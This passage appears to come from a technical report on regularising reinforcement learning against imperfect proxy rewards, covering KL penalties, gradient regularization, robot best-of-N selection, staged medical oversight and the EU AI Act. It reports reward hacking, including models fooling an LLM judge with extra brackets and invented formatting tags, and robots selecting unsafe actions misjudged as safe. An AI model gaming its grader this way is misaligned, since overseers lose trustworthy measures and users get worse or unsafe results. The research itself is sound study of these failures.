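A penalty can still be useful for other reasons. In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained models to write database queries, with a reward that depended mostly on whether a query returned the right rows. They set the KL coefficient to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and then zero. In a test on a small model, this schedule gave accuracy about 2.1 percentage points higher than no penalty.

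The penalty helped by keeping the model's outputs varied. Without it, entropy, a measure of that variety, collapsed within 40 steps and accuracy stalled. With the schedule, entropy fell about half as fast and the model was still improving after step 100. Kakkar and colleagues compared the schedule only with no penalty, so a small constant penalty might have worked just as well.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a similar failure. When the reward came only at the end of a task and was rarely positive, removing the KL term made errors increase during training. However, that term measured distance from the recent policy that generated the training data, so it limited how fast the policy changed but not how far it could eventually move from its starting point.

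Training against a correct checker can also go too far. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with no KL penalty. Its reward on the training problems kept rising, but its accuracy on a separate set of competition problems eventually fell. Success on the training problems had become a poor proxy for success on new ones, even though the checker graded each answer correctly.

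The researchers returned to the best saved version, made it the reference policy and continued training with four KL coefficients. Values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the fall, and a value of 1 prevented it but also stopped the model from improving. They explain that the penalty applies when a model writes answers that the reference policy rarely writes, but hardly applies when the model abandons good methods that the reference policy often uses. The model can therefore settle on a few shortcuts with little penalty.

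The alternative, ARMOR, adds one correct answer from the reference policy to each group of answers the model learns from. It also trains a mixture of the new policy and the reference policy, and updates the reference policy from time to time. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of competition problems.

| Model and original training method | Best version before ARMOR | After ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
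| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 40.6% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, QAE | 43.1% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 45.6% | 54.3% |

The averages include the AIME 2024 problems, which Huang, Wu and colleagues also used to select the saved versions they reported. On the AIME 2025 problems, which they did not use for selection, the gains were 2.9, 0.2 and 6.4 points. Accuracy on general science and knowledge questions fell slightly for the model trained with QAE and rose for the other two.

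### Where a learned model judges the answers

The clearest evidence that the judge should affect the KL coefficient comes from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), which trained small models on the same school mathematics problems with two different judges. In some runs a program checked the answers, and in others a 1.5-billion-parameter language model graded them. The table shows true accuracy on test problems.

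| Training method | 0.5B model, program | 1.5B model, program | 0.5B model, judge | 1.5B model, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the program, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 8 points and made little difference to the larger one. With the judge, the larger model's accuracy fell to 1.9% without a penalty and rose to 55.5% with one. Unpenalised models learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer. A stronger judge might have been harder to fool, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large systems.

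Gradient regularization penalises the squared size of the gradient rather than distance from the reference policy. The gradient's size measures how sharply the average proxy score responds to small changes in the model's weights. The penalty steers training away from narrow peaks in the score, where Ackermann and colleagues argue exploits often lie. But a broad region of high scores can also be wrong, and the method could then make reward hacking worse.

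They also studied periodic resets of the reference policy. In theory these have the same effect as a smaller β, but in a summarisation task no fixed β matched the results with resets. For a 1-billion-parameter model, resets raised the share of summaries that beat a human-written reference from 62.2% to 78.1%, as scored by a larger reward model. The researchers think that training long enough between resets moves the policy to flatter regions, where the proxy is more accurate.

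On general instructions, the best method depended less on model size. The table shows the share of replies that beat a reference reply.

| Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

These figures are weaker evidence than the mathematics results. GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences for training the reward model and also judged the final replies, so the test could not reveal mistakes that GPT-4.1 nano makes.

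### Tightening the penalty only where the proxy is doubtful

One product may contain several domains, and choosing q separately for each can raise the guarantee. Suppose the whole hidden cost in the running example comes from the tenth of customer questions that concern refunds. Then k is 0.5 for those questions and zero for the rest, so the average is still 0.05. With q = 0.1 for every question, the company guarantees 9.0. With q = 0.32 for refund questions and full optimisation for the rest, it guarantees about 9.7.

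Fully optimising on questions that seem safe is risky if the sorting is imperfect. If a tenth of the harm comes from those questions, the company should use q = 0.033 for them and q = 0.3 for refund questions. The guarantee is then 9.4, still better than with a single setting.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to image generators, but identifies doubtful outputs during training. It compares an image's rank within its batch under the proxy with its average rank under two other reward models, and treats the image as suspicious if the proxy ranks it much higher. Only the most suspicious images, about 10% of the total, receive a KL penalty. GARDO also resets the reference policy periodically and gives extra credit to good images that differ from the rest.

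One experiment rewarded images for showing legible text, and another rewarded them for following complicated instructions, such as how many objects to draw. The table shows the proxy score and HPSv3, a measure of human preferences that was not used in training.

| Method | Text: proxy | Text: HPSv3 | Instructions: proxy | Instructions: HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
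| No penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 0.95 | 6.73 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO kept nearly all of the proxy gain and avoided most of the loss in quality. But the ordinary, uniform KL penalty scored higher on HPSv3 in both experiments, and on the instruction task GARDO scored below the original model. A developer who cares mainly about avoiding damage could reasonably prefer the KL penalty. GARDO also depends on the other reward models detecting what the proxy misses. If all three models gave high scores to confident false promises, GARDO would not penalize any of those replies.

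### Robots

Robots can injure people, and a later correction cannot undo an injury. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* tested how far selection by an imperfect checker can be trusted in simulated tasks, some near human hands. The robot's policy proposed N short sequences of movements, a simulator predicted the result of each, and the robot carried out the one with the best combined score for progress and safety.

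The researchers introduced three kinds of error into the predictions. One added random noise to the positions of objects, and the others made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. Averaged over 60 tasks and all three kinds of error, raising N from 1 to 75 increased safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% and reduced the share of attempts with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With accurate predictions, the same increase would have reduced violations to 4.5%.

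Some tasks had much worse results than the averages. In the hardest group of tasks near people, with an arm that responded too strongly, raising N from 30 to 75 lowered safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. The researchers singled out such cases because they showed more reward hacking, so they are examples of what can happen rather than typical results.

The researchers tried discarding every candidate that the simulator predicted to be unsafe and choosing the best of the rest, but this safety threshold did not solve the problem. Under position noise, the number of decisions that still selected an unsafe action rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. The larger pool contained more unsafe actions that the simulator predicted to be safe.

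They also tried soft selection, as Khalaf and colleagues did with summaries. With N = 75, they tested four levels of sharpness from 0.5 to 16, with higher levels favoring high scores more strongly. The table compares always picking the top scorer with using one of the better levels for each error.

| Error in the predictions | Sharpness | Safe completion: top scorer | Safe completion: soft | Violations: top scorer | Violations: soft |
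|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 16 | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 8 | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noisy positions | 2 | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

No single level was best on both measures under every type of error, so a developer needs to know both the kind and the size of the mistakes the checker makes. Changing the relative weights of safety and progress was no more reliable. It helped slightly when the arm responded too strongly, but made both measures worse when the arm responded too weakly.

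In a different kind of control problem, a cautious default worked better. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) varied the limit on KL divergence in ten simulated domains. In most of them, performance stayed flat or fell as the limit rose, so a small limit was a reliable choice. The exception was a large puzzle, where the policy had to move further from its starting point to do well.

### Medicine: oversight that loosens in stages

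A developer can also limit what a system may do and have people check its decisions. Suppose an AI system issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews decisions after the prescriptions are issued. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample of decisions.

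The short list limits the harm from any one decision, whatever the system has learned. The stages affect how much harm reaches patients and how soon somebody notices it. In the first stage, a physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it. In the second, the physician can only correct it afterward, and in the third, some mistakes may go unnoticed.

If physicians find no harmful prescriptions among the first 100 patients, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 3%. If they still find none after 500 patients, that limit falls to about 0.6%. But a harm that affects one patient in 10,000 would have a 95% chance of not appearing in the first 500. The case for loosening oversight therefore depends largely on how little harm the permitted treatments can do, and the same schedule would be much harder to defend for a drug that occasionally kills.

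Removing a check should also affect the conservatism setting. Suppose a similar scheme covered the company's assistant, and staff who approved its drafts caught three quarters of the hidden harm. Without their approval step, four times as much harm would reach customers. Under the worst-case rule, the company should then double q, unless the first stage gave it reason to lower its estimate of k.

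### Legal limits on remaining risk

The law may partly determine how cautious a developer must make a system. Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to identify foreseeable risks and reduce them as far as technically feasible through design. The remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable". Providers must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined beforehand.

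High-risk systems under the EU AI Act include many used in hiring, education and access to essential services, and some medical devices. An ordinary customer-service assistant would usually not be high-risk. The Act originally applied its duties for most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Providers need to check which date now applies to their systems.

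Article 9 is closest to satisficing, because the provider has to meet a standard rather than find the best tradeoff. Fixing the thresholds in advance also makes it harder to relax them once a system has scored well. But the article gives no number for acceptable risk, so the provider still has to choose and defend one.

A limit on harm alone also responds to stakes differently from the worst-case rule. Suppose the company accepts an average hidden harm of up to 0.5 points per reply. Since the harm can be as high as k/q, q must be at least k/0.5. When k = 0.05, both rules give q = 0.1. If k rises to 0.2, the limit requires q = 0.4, while the worst-case rule gives 0.2. The stricter setting guarantees 7.5 instead of 8.0, because the limit is set without considering the benefit the company gives up to meet it.
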